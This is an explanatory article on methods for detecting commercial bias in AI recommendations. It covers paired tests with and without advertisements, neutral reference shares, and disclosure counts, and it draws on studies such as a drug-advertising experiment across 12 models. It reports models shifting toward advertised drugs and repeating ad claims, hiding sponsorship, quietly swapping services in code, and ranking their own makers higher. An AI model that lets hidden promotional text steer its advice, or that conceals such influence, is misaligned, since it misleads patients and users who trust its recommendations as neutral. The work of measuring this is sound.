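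The tester must also decide where the promotion goes, whether it carries a label, and whether it only describes the product or also tells the model to recommend it. A promotion that tells the model to recommend the product would mainly test whether the model follows instructions. Adding a promotion also makes the prompt longer and more commercial in tone, so a third version with an advertisement for something irrelevant, such as a mattress, helps separate the effect of this advertisement from the effect of any advertisement.

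Finally, the tester compares the answers and records which option each one names, though the name alone may not be enough. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes two chatbots that give the same suitable advice, but only one offers one-click booking with an affiliated clinic. A tester who recorded only the advice would miss this difference. The article proposes comparing both the content of the answers and the links, defaults and bookings that come with them. It would treat a difference that remains after controls as a reason to investigate, not as proof of intent. Similarly, any paired test can show that a promotion caused a change without showing that anyone at the company intended it.

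### Counting the pairs

Each pair of answers can turn out in four ways. The model may name the promoted option both times, neither time, only with the promotion, or only without it. Let n be the number of pairs, b the number that move toward the promoted option when the promotion is added, and c the number that move away from it. The directional shift is

directional shift = (b − c) / n

When the model names the promoted option both with and without the promotion, that pair adds equally to the option's share in each condition, so it doesn't affect the difference between the two shares.

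Here is an invented test with 200 pairs, in which b is 40 and c is 12.

| | Promoted drug, with the ad | Another drug, with the ad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted drug, without the ad | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Another drug, without the ad | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Total | 98 | 102 | 200 |

The model names the promoted drug in 70 of 200 answers (35%) without the advertisement and in 98 of 200 (49%) with it. The shift is 14 percentage points, or (40 − 12) / 200.

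To judge whether chance could explain this, testers can use a statistic that the psychologist Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947:

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the promotion has no net effect, a pair that changes is as likely to move toward the promoted drug as away from it, like a fair coin toss. Of the 52 pairs that changed, about 26 should then have moved toward it, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 52, or 3.6. But 40 did, which is 14 more than expected, or 3.88 standard deviations. Squaring 3.88 gives 15.1, the same as 28² / 52. Without a net effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in only about 5% of tests and reach 15.1 in roughly one in ten thousand.

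Now suppose b and c are both 26. Again, 52 of the 200 answers change when the advertisement appears, but the shift and the statistic are both zero. A tester who reported only that "26% of recommendations changed" would give the same figure for both tests, although the advertiser gained 28 recommendations in the first and none in the second.

Random sampling alone can produce many changes in both directions. If a model names the promoted drug 32% of the time under both conditions, and its answers are independent, the chance that a given pair moves toward the drug is 0.68 × 0.32, or about 22%, and the chance that it moves away is the same. In 200 pairs, that makes about 44 changes each way even if the promotion has no influence. The test for influence therefore uses the difference between b and c rather than their total.

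A statistic of zero doesn't prove that the promotion had no effect. The standard error of the shift is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which comes to 3.5 points in the first test and 3.6 in the second. The first result is therefore 14 points, give or take about 7. The second is 0, also give or take about 7, so the true shift might still be 5 points in either direction. The calculation also treats the pairs as independent, so 200 different cases provide much better evidence than 200 repeats of one case.

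### Promoting the rival instead

A shift toward the promoted drug might have some other cause. Perhaps A is the best-known drug in its class, and any commercial language in the prompt makes the model more likely to name a well-known drug. An advertisement for A would then raise A's share, but so would an advertisement for a competitor.

To find out, the tester reruns the cases with an advertisement for a rival. If the promotion is causing the shift in recommendations, the shift should reverse direction. The table below combines the shares from the first example with two invented results for an advertisement for B.

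| | A | B | C | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advertisement | 32% | 32% | 32% | 4% |
| Advertisement for A | 56% | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Advertisement for B, if the model follows advertisements | 20% | 56% | 20% | 4% |
| Advertisement for B, if any advertisement favours A | 54% | 21% | 21% | 4% |

In both versions, the advertisement for A seems to add 24 points to A's share. In the version where the model favours whoever advertises, A's share falls 36 points, from 56% to 20%, when B advertises instead. In the version where any advertisement raises A's share, it falls by only 2 points, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from something other than who was advertising. Accuracy is 96% in all four rows.

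Comparing the two advertisements directly also means that the prompts differ in little except the product, because both contain commercial text of about the same length and tone. Results often fall between the two extremes. If the advertisement for A gained 24 points and the one for B gained 8, the model would be following both to some degree, and the tester would have to work out whether A's text was more convincing or the model was more inclined to choose A.

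Random assignment can do a similar job, as in the flight experiments, where Wu and colleagues picked the sponsors at random.

### The drug advertising study

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai and Harvard Medical School ran the largest paired test of advertising in health advice, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. In May of that year, *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a comment with no experiment, had warned that overt or subtle advertising through language models might affect patients' choices. Omar's team reported no outside funding and no conflicts of interest, according to Portfolio.

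In February 2026, the team tested 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 33 clinical cases. It put the same cases to the models repeatedly, each time in a new conversation with one question and one reply, and collected 258,559 usable answers across four experiments.

Infobae's *Anuncios de medicamentos pueden influir en los consejos médicos de la IA* (2026) describes how the pairs worked. A physician wrote each case, and the model received it either alone or immediately after a clearly labeled advertisement for a real drug. The patient's details and the treatment options were the same in both versions. Inc. Russia notes that the advertisement gave information about the drug but did not ask the model to recommend it, so the results can't come from the model following an instruction.

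The main experiment used 13 cases involving prescription drugs. According to HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026), models had to recommend one of four named drugs. They chose a given drug 35.0% of the time without its advertisement and 47.6% of the time with it. Random choice would have selected each drug 25% of the time, so the models already chose the advertised drugs somewhat more often than chance before seeing the advertisements. Weighting the results equally, the team calculated a directional shift of 12.7 points (95% interval 9.1 to 16.2), which means a net switch to the advertised drug in about one answer in eight.

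Portfolio lists the results for each model. The shift can differ from the gap between the two shares by a few tenths of a point, probably because of the weighting.

| Model | Without the ad | With the ad | Shift, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.6% | 71.9% | +35.3 (23.7 to 46.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4% | 64.5% | +32.1 (21.8 to 41.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.6% | 60.7% | +22.2 (11.8 to 33.2) |
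| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.5% | 47.6% | +18.1 (6.5 to 31.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6% | 51.1% | +16.6 (6.8 to 27.5) |
| o4-mini | 36.2% | 45.5% | +9.3 (0.9 to 19.1) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 43.8% | +7.6 (0.2 to 17.1) |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.2% | 37.2% | +3.1 (−2.0 to 8.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8% | 43.3% | +8.5 (1.2 to 17.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.9% | 35.7% | +3.8 (−7.5 to 13.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.2% | 35.6% | −0.6 (−14.1 to 12.9) |
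| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.4% | 34.5% | −3.6 (−17.0 to 8.6) |
| All models | 35.0% | 47.6% | +12.7 (9.1 to 16.2) |

For eight of the 12 models, the whole interval lies above zero, so an effect is clear, though the intervals for o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini are only just above zero. The other four intervals include zero.

The intervals for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both include zero, but they support different conclusions. GPT-5.2's runs from −2.0 to 8.3, which rules out a large effect on the average of these cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average shift is closer to zero, but its interval is more than twice as wide and allows for a shift of 12 points toward the advertised drug or 14 points away from it. Both models answered the same cases, so the interval is probably wider because the effect of advertising varied more from case to case. An advertisement may have raised the drug's share in some cases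 and lowered it in others. GPT-5.2's result is decent evidence that advertising barely moved its average, but whether it moved the average for the larger Claude models remains unknown.

The average shift was 29.8 points for Google's models, 10.9 for OpenAI's and about 2 for Anthropic's, according to the preliminary version of the study that Inc. Russia cites, and the figures in the table give the same averages. The researchers present these comparisons as descriptive and did not identify what in the models' development or training might explain them. Model size may explain part of the gap between companies. All three Google models come from its Flash line, which is built for speed and low cost, while the selections from OpenAI and Anthropic include larger models. Within each company's list, the smaller or older models generally shifted more.

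### Four complete reversals

In four model-case pairs, one of them involving heart failure, the model never chose the drug without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement. Several news reports call these four cases or scenarios, which makes it sound as though all 12 models reversed their choices. HealthDay's later report and Portfolio both make clear that each reversal involved one model on one case.

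The four complete reversals make up fewer than 3% of the 156 combinations of 12 models and 13 cases. If every combination has equal weight, they account for about 2.6 points of the 12.7-point average shift. Without them, the average would still be a little over 10 points, so the overall result does not depend on a few extreme cases.

The reversals matter more than the 12.7-point average to anyone who uses one of those models on such a case, because in these four combinations advertising completely determined the decision. A hospital that took the average to mean a small effect on every decision could badly underestimate the effect on a particular group of patients, such as those with heart failure.

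### Better agreement with guidelines

In the main experiment, agreement with medical guidelines rose by 3.6 points when the advertisements were present. A team that tracked only this score would have concluded that the advertisements made the models slightly better.

Both results can hold if, for example, the advertised drug always agreed with the guidelines. Its share rose by 12.7 points, so the other drugs' combined share fell by the same amount. Answers that did not agree with the guidelines fell by 3.6 points, so the remaining 9.1 points must have come from other drugs that did agree with them. On that assumption, about seven-tenths of the shift was from one acceptable drug to another, which did not affect the guideline score, and the rest counted as an improvement.

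A defender of the cost-based view might take the 3.6 points as grounds to welcome the advertisements. On the paired view, a gain of this kind is an accident of who advertised. If the makers of the less suitable drugs had bought the space, a model that follows advertisements could have moved the other way, and the experiment gives no evidence that it first checks whether the advertiser deserves the recommendation. A team could test this by advertising the drug that agrees best with the guidelines in one set of runs and the one that agrees least in another. If recommendations shifted about equally toward each advertised drug, the improvement would be luck. If only the better drug gained, the models would be using the advertisement much more selectively.

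Omar and colleagues tested whether advertising led models to endorse dietary supplements that lack scientific support, and whether it led them to choose a drug that was less suitable for the patient or that the patient should not take at all. Endorsement of the supplements fell by 0.6 points and selection of the unsuitable drugs rose by 0.7, but neither change was statistically clear. Models seem to resist advertising when they have a strong medical reason to. That fits the hiring test described earlier, in which a flattering cue stopped working on GPT-4o once the other candidates were obviously worse.

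But the two results don't rule out small effects, as Portfolio points out. A true rise of 0.7 points would mean seven more unsuitable recommendations in every thousand, which would matter a great deal in a service with millions of users. The study also doesn't show where a model stops following the advertisement in the wide range between equally good and clearly inferior drugs.

### Reasons taken from the advertisement

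In the main experiment, the researchers counted the models' choices. In a further test, they required three models that had reacted differently to advertising (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6) to explain their choices. This test produced 2,340 answers, 1,560 of which came after an advertisement.

Advertising raised the share of answers that recommended the promoted drug by an average of 14.2 percentage points. The same three models shifted by an average of 15.0 points in the main experiment, based on the figures in the table, so having to justify a choice evidently did little to reduce the effect. The researchers treated this test as exploratory, and it does not independently confirm the main result.

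When the models chose the advertised drug, their medical reasoning included 52.7% of the advertisement's claims on average, compared with 19.4% in the other answers. Part of that gap would exist without any steering, because an answer that recommends a drug tends to mention the same benefits that the drug's advertisement lists. A stricter comparison would use only answers that chose that drug, and compare how many of the claims they included with and without the advertisement.

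The models rated their confidence close to the maximum on a three-point scale, even when they chose the advertised drug. In 29.9% of the 1,560 answers, the model told the user that it had seen an advertisement. Omar told reporters he was surprised by "how reasonable the answers often appeared". A doctor who read one of these answers would find a suitable drug, a fluent justification and high confidence, and in about seven cases out of ten, no sign that a drug company had supplied some of the text.

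### From the experiment to the clinic

The experiment establishes that placing an advertisement of this kind at the start of the user's own message changed which drug many of these models chose, but it does not establish that patients would be harmed. The researchers did not test complete chatbot services, or banners that appear beside an answer without entering the text that the model receives. They also did not test whether the same product information would have had a similar effect without the advertising label, so the experiment can't show how much of the shift came from the facts in the advertisement and how much from its promotional nature.

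The team suggested that promotional text could reach a model outside the laboratory through a web search, another AI system, or background text that an app adds to the conversation. None of these routes requires a chatbot company to sell advertisements. They also matter for people in the European Union, where a 2001 directive generally prohibits advertising prescription drugs to the public. The study did not examine whether users there receive affected answers.

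The researchers also did not measure how the recommendations affected prescriptions, spending or health. Doctors may notice a questionable suggestion, or may have settled on a drug before they ask. Inc. Russia cites a survey by Doximity, an online network for doctors, in which 85% of 3,379 American physicians used AI at work at least once a week and about two-thirds regularly checked its medical information themselves. But checking whether a drug is suitable would not help much, because the advertised drug usually is suitable. Doctors would have to know that there was an advertisement and run the question again without it.

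Omar and colleagues recommend that developers test their own systems with and without promotional content. They also want companies to disclose when a model has received advertising and to keep promotional material separate from clinical advice. According to Infobae, the team plans to study how people and AI systems interact in real clinical cases.

### A tilt that was already there

A model can also overreact against advertising. Suppose a developer trains a model to distrust advertisements, and it starts avoiding whichever drug is advertised. The directional shift becomes negative, and patients who would have done better on that drug miss out on it because its maker advertised. On this view, the advertisement has still determined the recommendation, but a tester who looked only for positive shifts would count the result as a success. Claude Opus 4.6's shift of −3.6 points might be such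 an effect, though the interval is far too wide to tell.

The larger difficulty is that a paired test measures only the change from the version without the promotion. Suppose one model recommends a drug 30% of the time without an advertisement and 50% of the time with it, while another recommends the same drug 90% of the time without the advertisement and 92% with it. The second model shifts by 2 points rather than 20, so it looks ten times more resistant to influence. But its users almost always get the same recommendation. That is fine if the drug is best for nine patients in ten. If the reason is instead that years of marketing filled the web pages the developer trained the model on, the influence is present in both versions, and subtracting one from the other removes it from the result.

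In Omar and colleagues' main experiment, the models chose a drug 35.0% of the time before the researchers advertised it, compared with the 25% that an even split among four drugs would give. The extra ten percentage points could reflect good medicine, famous names or old advertising. A paired test can't separate these explanations unless the tester can also remove the older influence, and there is usually no copy of a trained model without it.

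## The view that recommendations should be compared with a neutral reference

When a bias comes from old marketing in a model's training data, a tester cannot switch off its source. The tester can detect the bias only by collecting many answers and counting how often each option comes up.

Human advisers can be biased in the same way. A client who asks where to open a savings account and is told the name of a good bank has no reason to complain. But an investigator might find that the adviser named that bank to 98 of the last 100 clients, although a dozen banks offer similar accounts. That would be a reason to question the adviser, and none of the 98 clients could have known it. If a model advises millions of people this way, the other banks may lose most of their new customers.

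The investigator is comparing the adviser with an imaginary unbiased one. A reference distribution is the spread of recommendations that a tester expects such an adviser to give. If p(k) is the share of a model's recommendations that go to option k, and r(k) is that option's share in the reference distribution, then

excess share of k = p(k) − r(k)

A positive result means that the model recommends the option more often than the unbiased adviser would. The tester needs only the model's answers and the reference, and doesn't have to know who paid, what the system prompt contains or how the developer trained the model. The main difficulty is choosing r.

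### What an unbiased adviser would recommend

The simplest neutral reference is equal shares, where each of three providers should get a third of the recommendations. This is reasonable if all three are equally good for the people asking. The shares also depend on whether the tester lists products or companies. If one company sells four of ten products and six other companies sell one each, equal shares by product give the first company 40%, while equal shares by company give it 14%.

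One possible neutral reference is market share, which reflects what people buy. It is a sound reference only if buyers chose well and resemble the people who ask the model. It also favors current market leaders. A better product released last month has almost no market share, so an adviser who recommended it widely would look biased.

Using measured quality as the reference, such as scores on an independent test, gives new products a fairer chance, as long as the test covers what users care about. But test scores rank the options and don't show how often an adviser should recommend each one. If one option is best for everybody, an unbiased adviser recommends it every time.

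Testers can also compare a model's recommendations with experts' choices, such as the prescriptions doctors write. Experts consider details that a test score omits. This comparison is valid only if the experts saw similar cases and nobody steered them. The second condition is doubtful in medicine, where drug companies send sales representatives to doctors.

### Cloud services in generated code

A programmer who asks a model for code that uses an outside service, for example to turn speech into text, may accept whichever service the model picks. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, for preferences among such services. They collected 30 types of task, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting, and found at least five services from different providers for each. They sent each request for code to every model 20 times and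 obtained 20,026 usable answers. The prompts named no provider, so there was no promotion to remove.

The answers were often very concentrated. In speech recognition, DeepSeek-V2.5 used a Google service in 98.6% of its programs, and the seven models together did so in more than 78.7% of theirs. To summarise this concentration, the researchers used the Gini index, which economists commonly use to measure inequality of income. The tester sorts the n providers from least to most recommended, calls their counts x₁ to xₙ, and calculates

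Gini index = sum over i of (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n × total count)

The index is 0 when every provider gets the same number of recommendations, so it uses equal shares as the reference. It rises toward 1 as one provider gets more of them. For three providers with shares of 15%, 25% and 60%, the weights (2i − n − 1) are −2, 0 and 2, so the index is (−30 + 0 + 120) / 300, or 0.30. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the median across tasks and models was 0.80.

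The Gini index measures how concentrated recommendations are, not which provider they favour. Shares of 60/25/15 give 0.30 whichever provider leads. If a promotion raised the smallest provider from 15% to 60% and pushed the leader down to 15%, the index would still be 0.30, although 45% of recommendations had moved to the promoted provider. A tester who tracked only the Gini index would miss this shift for much the same reason as one who tracked only accuracy.

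The index also depends on the number of providers on the list. Shares of 60/25/15 among three providers give an index of 0.30, but adding seven providers that the model never picks raises it to 0.79. A median of 0.80 is therefore less extreme than it may sound, and comparing the index between tasks with lists of different lengths can be misleading.

A high index value doesn't have to involve a company. For sending email, GPT-4o had an index of 0.85 because 80.4% of its programs used SMTP, an open standard that no single seller owns. Llama 3.1 used SMTP in 19.7% of its programs and had an index of 0.55, so it looks fairer by this measure even though it relied less on the open standard.

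Zhang and colleagues also found that Google was the most common choice in 8 to 13 of the 30 tasks, depending on the model. But Google had a suitable service for 28 of the tasks, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 tasks where all three had a suitable service, most models preferred Amazon, and only Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 preferred Google. An unbiased adviser can only recommend services that exist, so any neutral reference has to account for what each provider offers.

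### The same shares against different references

Suppose a model gives provider A 60% of its recommendations and two other providers 25% and 15%. The table compares A's 60% with each kind of reference. All values except equal shares are invented.

| Reference | A's share in the reference | A's excess share, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | +27 |
| Market share | 65% | −5 |
| Measured quality, if A is best for everyone | 100% | −40 |
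| Expert practice | 45% | +15 |

A tester who used equal shares as the neutral reference would report a strong tilt toward A, while one who used market share would report a slight tilt away from it, even though both had counted the same answers correctly. Asking the model more times would make each estimate more precise but would not show which tester is right.

Whether Amazon was overrepresented in the cloud-hosting results also depends on the reference. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that gives Amazon 32% of the cloud market and Microsoft Azure 23%. Amazon's services appeared in just over 30% of the models' cloud-hosting programs, and Azure's in 2%. Amazon was therefore close to its market share, while Azure was 21 points below its own. The list had at least five providers, so an equal share would be at most 20%, and Amazon was at least 10 points above that.

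Azure falls far short of its market share and probably of an equal share too, so its case is more convincing than Amazon's. But a share of the whole cloud market may be the wrong comparison, because the prompts asked for short Python programs, and many of Azure's customers may be companies that never ask a model for one. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which doesn't describe much of what cloud companies sell.

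Market share is also a poor guide to what models recommend. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) reports that six models often left out large, established brands when a prompt named only a product category. It found very limited evidence that models simply favour popular brands. Google search volume was the best predictor of a brand's recommendations, while advertising spending added little once the analysis controlled for related measures. These correlations don't establish why a model names a brand.

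When the researchers described what a shopper needed, some of the missing brands appeared in the recommendations. Using other questions, they also found that a model could know a brand well and still rarely recommend it. So the spread of recommendations across brands, when measured with questions that give no details, such as which laptop to buy, may not apply to people who explain what they want.

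### When the user has already chosen a service

When a programmer asks for help with code that already uses a service, that service is the reference. Unless the task requires a change, the model should keep it, whatever its market share. Zhang and colleagues started this part of their study after Gemini 1.5 Flash was asked to fix a program and replaced the free speech tool Dragonfly with Google Speech Recognition, a paid service. GPT-3.5 fixed the same program and kept Dragonfly.

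They then gave the models programs that already used a particular service and asked them to fix errors, translate the code into Java, add tests, add a feature or remove unused code. In 571,057 answers, they counted 11,582 replacements, an average rate of 2%. The rate ranged from 1.4% for DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 to 3.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Google was the most common replacement, at 14.9% of cases, and models removed Microsoft most often, at 11.5%. The new services were quite varied. Translating code and fixing errors led to the most replacements, while adding tests or features led to one only 0.3% of the time. Some replacements during translation may have been unavoidable, because a tool written for Python may have no Java version.

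Even a 2% rate matters because replacements are easy to miss. In a study with human participants, 87% did not directly notice the change and would have accepted the code. On a set of prompts chosen to include many that cause replacements, an instruction to answer fairly and objectively made replacements more common in all seven models. GPT-3.5's rate rose from 27.3% to 44.3%. An instruction to use the named service cut it to 15.4% and lowered the rate in the other six models too. Unlike the fairness instruction, it does not leave the model to work out what fairness requires.

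### Models that rank their own makers

Measured quality is easier to use as a reference when the model ranks its options, because the tester can rank the same options by quality and compare the two rankings. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI companies for coding, mathematics, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and operational work. They compared each ranking with the companies' results on performance benchmarks.

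On average, the models ranked their own maker's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified. For example, if the benchmarks ranked a company second, its own model might rank it first in one list out of five and second in the other four. All three companies' models favored their own maker's products, and OpenAI's did so most strongly.

This reference has an advantage over equal shares, because a company that makes the best coding model gets credit for it. But it still assumes that the benchmarks cover everything that matters to a user. A model might rank its maker higher for reliability or price, which a mathematics benchmark doesn't measure. That would have to explain why the models of three rival companies each rank their own maker higher than its scores suggest. It seems more likely that at least some of the tilt is self-promotion. The review *Synthetic gatekeeping in health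 chatbots* lists a similar result from hiring, where automated systems favoured options associated with their own provider.

An average shift of 0.2 positions is small, but its effect depends on where in the ranking it occurs. Moving an option from fifth place to fourth would change few decisions, while moving it from second to first could change many, because people who ask for a recommendation often take the first one.

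### Brands and countries

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) built ChoiceEval, a framework that tests for favoured brands and countries at the same time. It covers ten topics, including electric cars, hotel chains and universities. For each topic, a model wrote 23 questions for each of nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget or concerned about the environment, for a total of 2,070 questions.

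In March 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 each question in a new conversation. GPT-4o then extracted the top five recommendations from each answer five times, and the researchers kept the most frequent names. When a person checked 15 questions per topic, all the lists matched the answers.

On average, each model's most common choice for a topic was in the top five in 70% to 76% of its answers. Tesla appeared in about nine out of ten answers about electric cars from all three models, and Samsung appeared in all of DeepSeek's answers about smartphones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models' preferences don't depend on the user's needs. That is a fair worry, but a brand can easily make a list of five. Samsung sells phones at most prices, so it could earn a place on nearly every list without ranking first on any of them.

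To test for favoured countries, Rienecker and colleagues compared how often American names and names from another region filled the top five places:

log ratio = log((American places + 0.5) / (places for the other region + 0.5))

The 0.5 prevents division by zero. A log ratio of 0 means that the two regions appear equally often. The researchers tested whether the average over the nine kinds of user differed from 0, so their main test compares the recommendations with equal shares by region. The table shows some of these averages as the number of American names per European name, along with the same ratio for the outside lists that the researchers used as a check.

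| Topic | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Outside list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 11.7 | 8.6 | 13.2 | 0.8 (top ten in the QS ranking) |
| Running shoes | 4.8 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.3 (top ten brands by sales) |
| Weekend cities | 47 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 0 (ten cities with most foreign visitors) |
| Laptops | 80 | 143 | 56 | none |

The largest ratios are the least informative. A count of 71 American places to no European ones gives a ratio of 143, and the researchers had already dropped any name that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. For laptops, this ratio shows only that models almost never recommend a European brand. Europe has few large laptop makers, so an unbiased adviser would rarely recommend one either. Gemini's answers were nearly even between American brands and those from Asia, which has many large laptop makers.

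The outside list for weekend trips is also a poor match. It lists the ten cities that attract the most international visitors, eight in Asia and two in Europe, but people choose a weekend destination largely by how close it is. The team asked its questions in English from Sweden, and much of the English-language web content about weekend trips is probably written for Americans.

The result for universities is stronger. The QS world university ranking has four American and five European universities in its top ten, while the models named 8 to 13 American universities for each European one. Equal shares, a market-style list and a quality ranking rest on different assumptions, so a tilt that remains under more than one of them is harder to attribute to the choice of reference. The running-shoe tilt also remains under more than one reference, but by a smaller margin.

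DeepSeek is Chinese, yet it named American universities even more often, relative to European ones, than GPT-4o or Gemini did. It also strongly favoured American universities over Asian ones. These figures don't support the idea that models favour the country where their developer is based. A source common to the models, such as the English-language web, could explain the pattern more easily.

### Brand-name drugs

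Equal shares are easiest to defend when the options are nearly the same, such as products with the same active ingredient. *I modelli IA tendono a consigliare i farmaci più visibili sul web* (2026), by the Italian news agency AGI, describes an audit of how AI models choose among such products, published in *Nature Health*. Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University led the audit, with colleagues from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas.

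The team gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a patient's illness and the active ingredient to use, then asked them to recommend up to three products approved by the US drug regulator. They combined each of 123 pairs of illness and ingredient with 1,440 patient backgrounds, which produced 177,120 cases and about 883,000 answers. Most of that volume comes from changing the patient, so the number of pairs matters much more than the number of answers for conclusions about which products models favour.

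Each pair had an average of 5.5 approved products, so an equal share would be around 18%. On average, the most recommended product took 97.5% of first places. AGI reports that the favourites were mainly brand-name drugs, products that are easy to find on Google and those with their own Wikipedia page. Some were no longer on sale.

The 97.5% consistency doesn't prove a harmful tilt, since a pharmacist who always named the cheapest equivalent would be just as consistent and would serve patients well. The result is troubling because, according to UA.News' *AI mostly recommends expensive branded drugs*, the models less often recommended the products that doctors prescribe more. The Ukrainian outlet Channel 24 reports that the models chose the most expensive option 74.5% of the time and matched doctors' actual prescriptions in 29.7% of answers.

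The 29.7% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often doctors agree with one another. If doctors chose among four products 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, two doctors picked at random would choose the same product in only 30% of cases (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01). Low agreement is normal when doctors' own choices vary, so the comparison of brands and prices is better evidence of bias.

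The team also estimated what would happen if purchases in the United States followed the models' recommendations. For the ingredients with complete price data, yearly costs would rise by about $55.6 million, or 1,019%, which implies an increase from about $5.5 million to $61 million. The estimate omits some steps between prescription and purchase, such as a pharmacist substituting a generic for the brand. A model may also use a brand name because it is more familiar, as with Zoloft and sertraline, and a doctor who reads it may still prescribe the generic.

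When the researchers asked for generic or cheaper products, the models changed their recommendations. The new recommendations were still concentrated on a few products, but they favored different ones, so a Gini index would have shown little of this improvement.

### Advertisements that differ only in the name

Testers can also create options that are equal. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied models at Microsoft that judge how well an advertisement matches a search. The researchers took 2,000 real pairs of a search and a retail advertisement, and replaced the advertiser's name with those of six retailers in turn. They did the same with two job sites in 878 pairs with job advertisements. None of the searches mentioned a company, so an advertisement for a black hat should match a search for "black hat"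 equally well whoever sells it.

This design resembles a paired test, but it compares advertisers with one another because every advertisement must name one. Equal treatment is a well-supported reference here because the model only has to judge relevance, and only the advertiser's name changes. Both models in the study, GPT-4o and a smaller model trained for the task, gave different results for different advertisers. One well-known retailer and one well-known job site generally did better, but more famous advertisers did not always do better than less famous ones.

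Wang and colleagues also tested whether the names were useful by removing them. The smaller model's performance hardly changed on searches that weren't aimed at a company, but fell on searches that were. Someone who searches for a particular shop wants that shop, so equal treatment is the wrong reference in that case. Judging relevance is also a narrower task than recommending a product, where a seller's reputation may be a legitimate reason to prefer that seller.

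### Why a model's own ratings are a poor reference

All of these references need outside data or carefully built cases. It would take much less work to ask the model how good each option is and check whether its recommendations agree. *Curbside Chatbots* collected both recommendations and ratings for mental health treatments. The audit asked 41 models open questions about 19 cases, and separately had 29 of them rate long lists of treatments from −3 (clearly wrong or harmful) to +3 (an excellent first choice). It aimed to describe the models' behaviour and used no answer key.

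The models tended to recommend treatments they rated highly. The rank correlation between how often they recommended a treatment and how highly they rated it was positive in all 76 combinations of case and treatment type, with a median of 0.57, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For each of the 29 models that both recommended and rated treatments, only 3% to 14% of its recommendations were treatments it had rated below zero.

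Agreement between a model's ratings and its recommendations is weak evidence of neutrality, because the same training shaped both. If old marketing made a model more likely to recommend a drug, it probably also made the model more likely to rate the drug well. Subtracting one from the other would then hide the bias, just as a paired test misses an influence that is present in both versions.

Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, rated only 4% of its own recommendations below zero, while the other models' ratings put 15% of them below zero. Ratings from other models are therefore a stricter check, though those models may have learned from many of the same web pages and so favour the same options.

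Disagreement between a model's recommendations and its ratings can also mislead. Claude Opus 5 rated 14% of its own recommendations below zero, the highest share among the models, because it suggested a wider range of treatments and rated them more strictly. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, the models recommended the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone in more than 80% of their answers to clinicians, yet rated both slightly below zero. The models were asked to rate the drugs as a first choice, but nearly all the answers that mentioned them presented them as an addition for patients whose first treatment had not worked well enough.

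## The view that hidden influence is the problem

A customer in a Toyota showroom doesn't need a neutral reference to know that the salesperson will recommend a Toyota. The customer can discount the praise, ask about drawbacks and visit another dealer. Suppose the same salesperson posed as an independent adviser and recommended the same car in the same words. The customer would feel cheated on learning the truth, even if the car was good and fairly priced.

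On this view, people can accept advertising they recognise, but presenting paid influence as neutral advice is wrong. If a labelled promotion and a hidden one each move 20 users in a hundred to the same product, the other comparisons treat them alike, because the directional shift and the regret are the same. This view separates them because users who know about the sponsor can take that into account. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) draws on a 1994 marketing theory which holds that people resist persuasion more when they recognise the tactics.

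Advertising is harder to recognise in a chatbot than on a web page. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* points out that an online advertisement has its own space, so people can scroll past it or block it. Many people fail to recognise advertisements even there. In a chatbot, the same model answers the question, picks the products to mention and words the descriptions. A test therefore has to cover both what the model tells the user and what the user notices.

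### Counting disclosures and detections

The disclosure rate is the share of answers that tell the user about the advertisement or sponsorship, and it depends on which answers the tester counts. The 29.9% in the drug study, for example, covers all answers that followed an advertisement, whichever drug the model chose. Suppose a model writes 100 such answers, recommends the promoted drug in 60 and mentions the advertisement in 30. If 20 of those 30 mentions are in answers that recommend a different drug, only 10 of the 60 answers that recommend the promoted drug mention the advertisement. The disclosure rate is then 30% overall but 17% for the users who most needed the disclosure, those who were recommended the promoted drug.

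Concealment of price and concealment of sponsorship need separate counts, since models in the flight study hid the sponsorship about three times as often as the price. For positive framing, a tester can compare how the model describes the promoted option with how it describes the others:

framing gap = share of promoted options described with a feature − share of other options described with it

The feature might be a superlative, a warning or a mention of the price. A gap of zero means the model treats the options alike in that respect.

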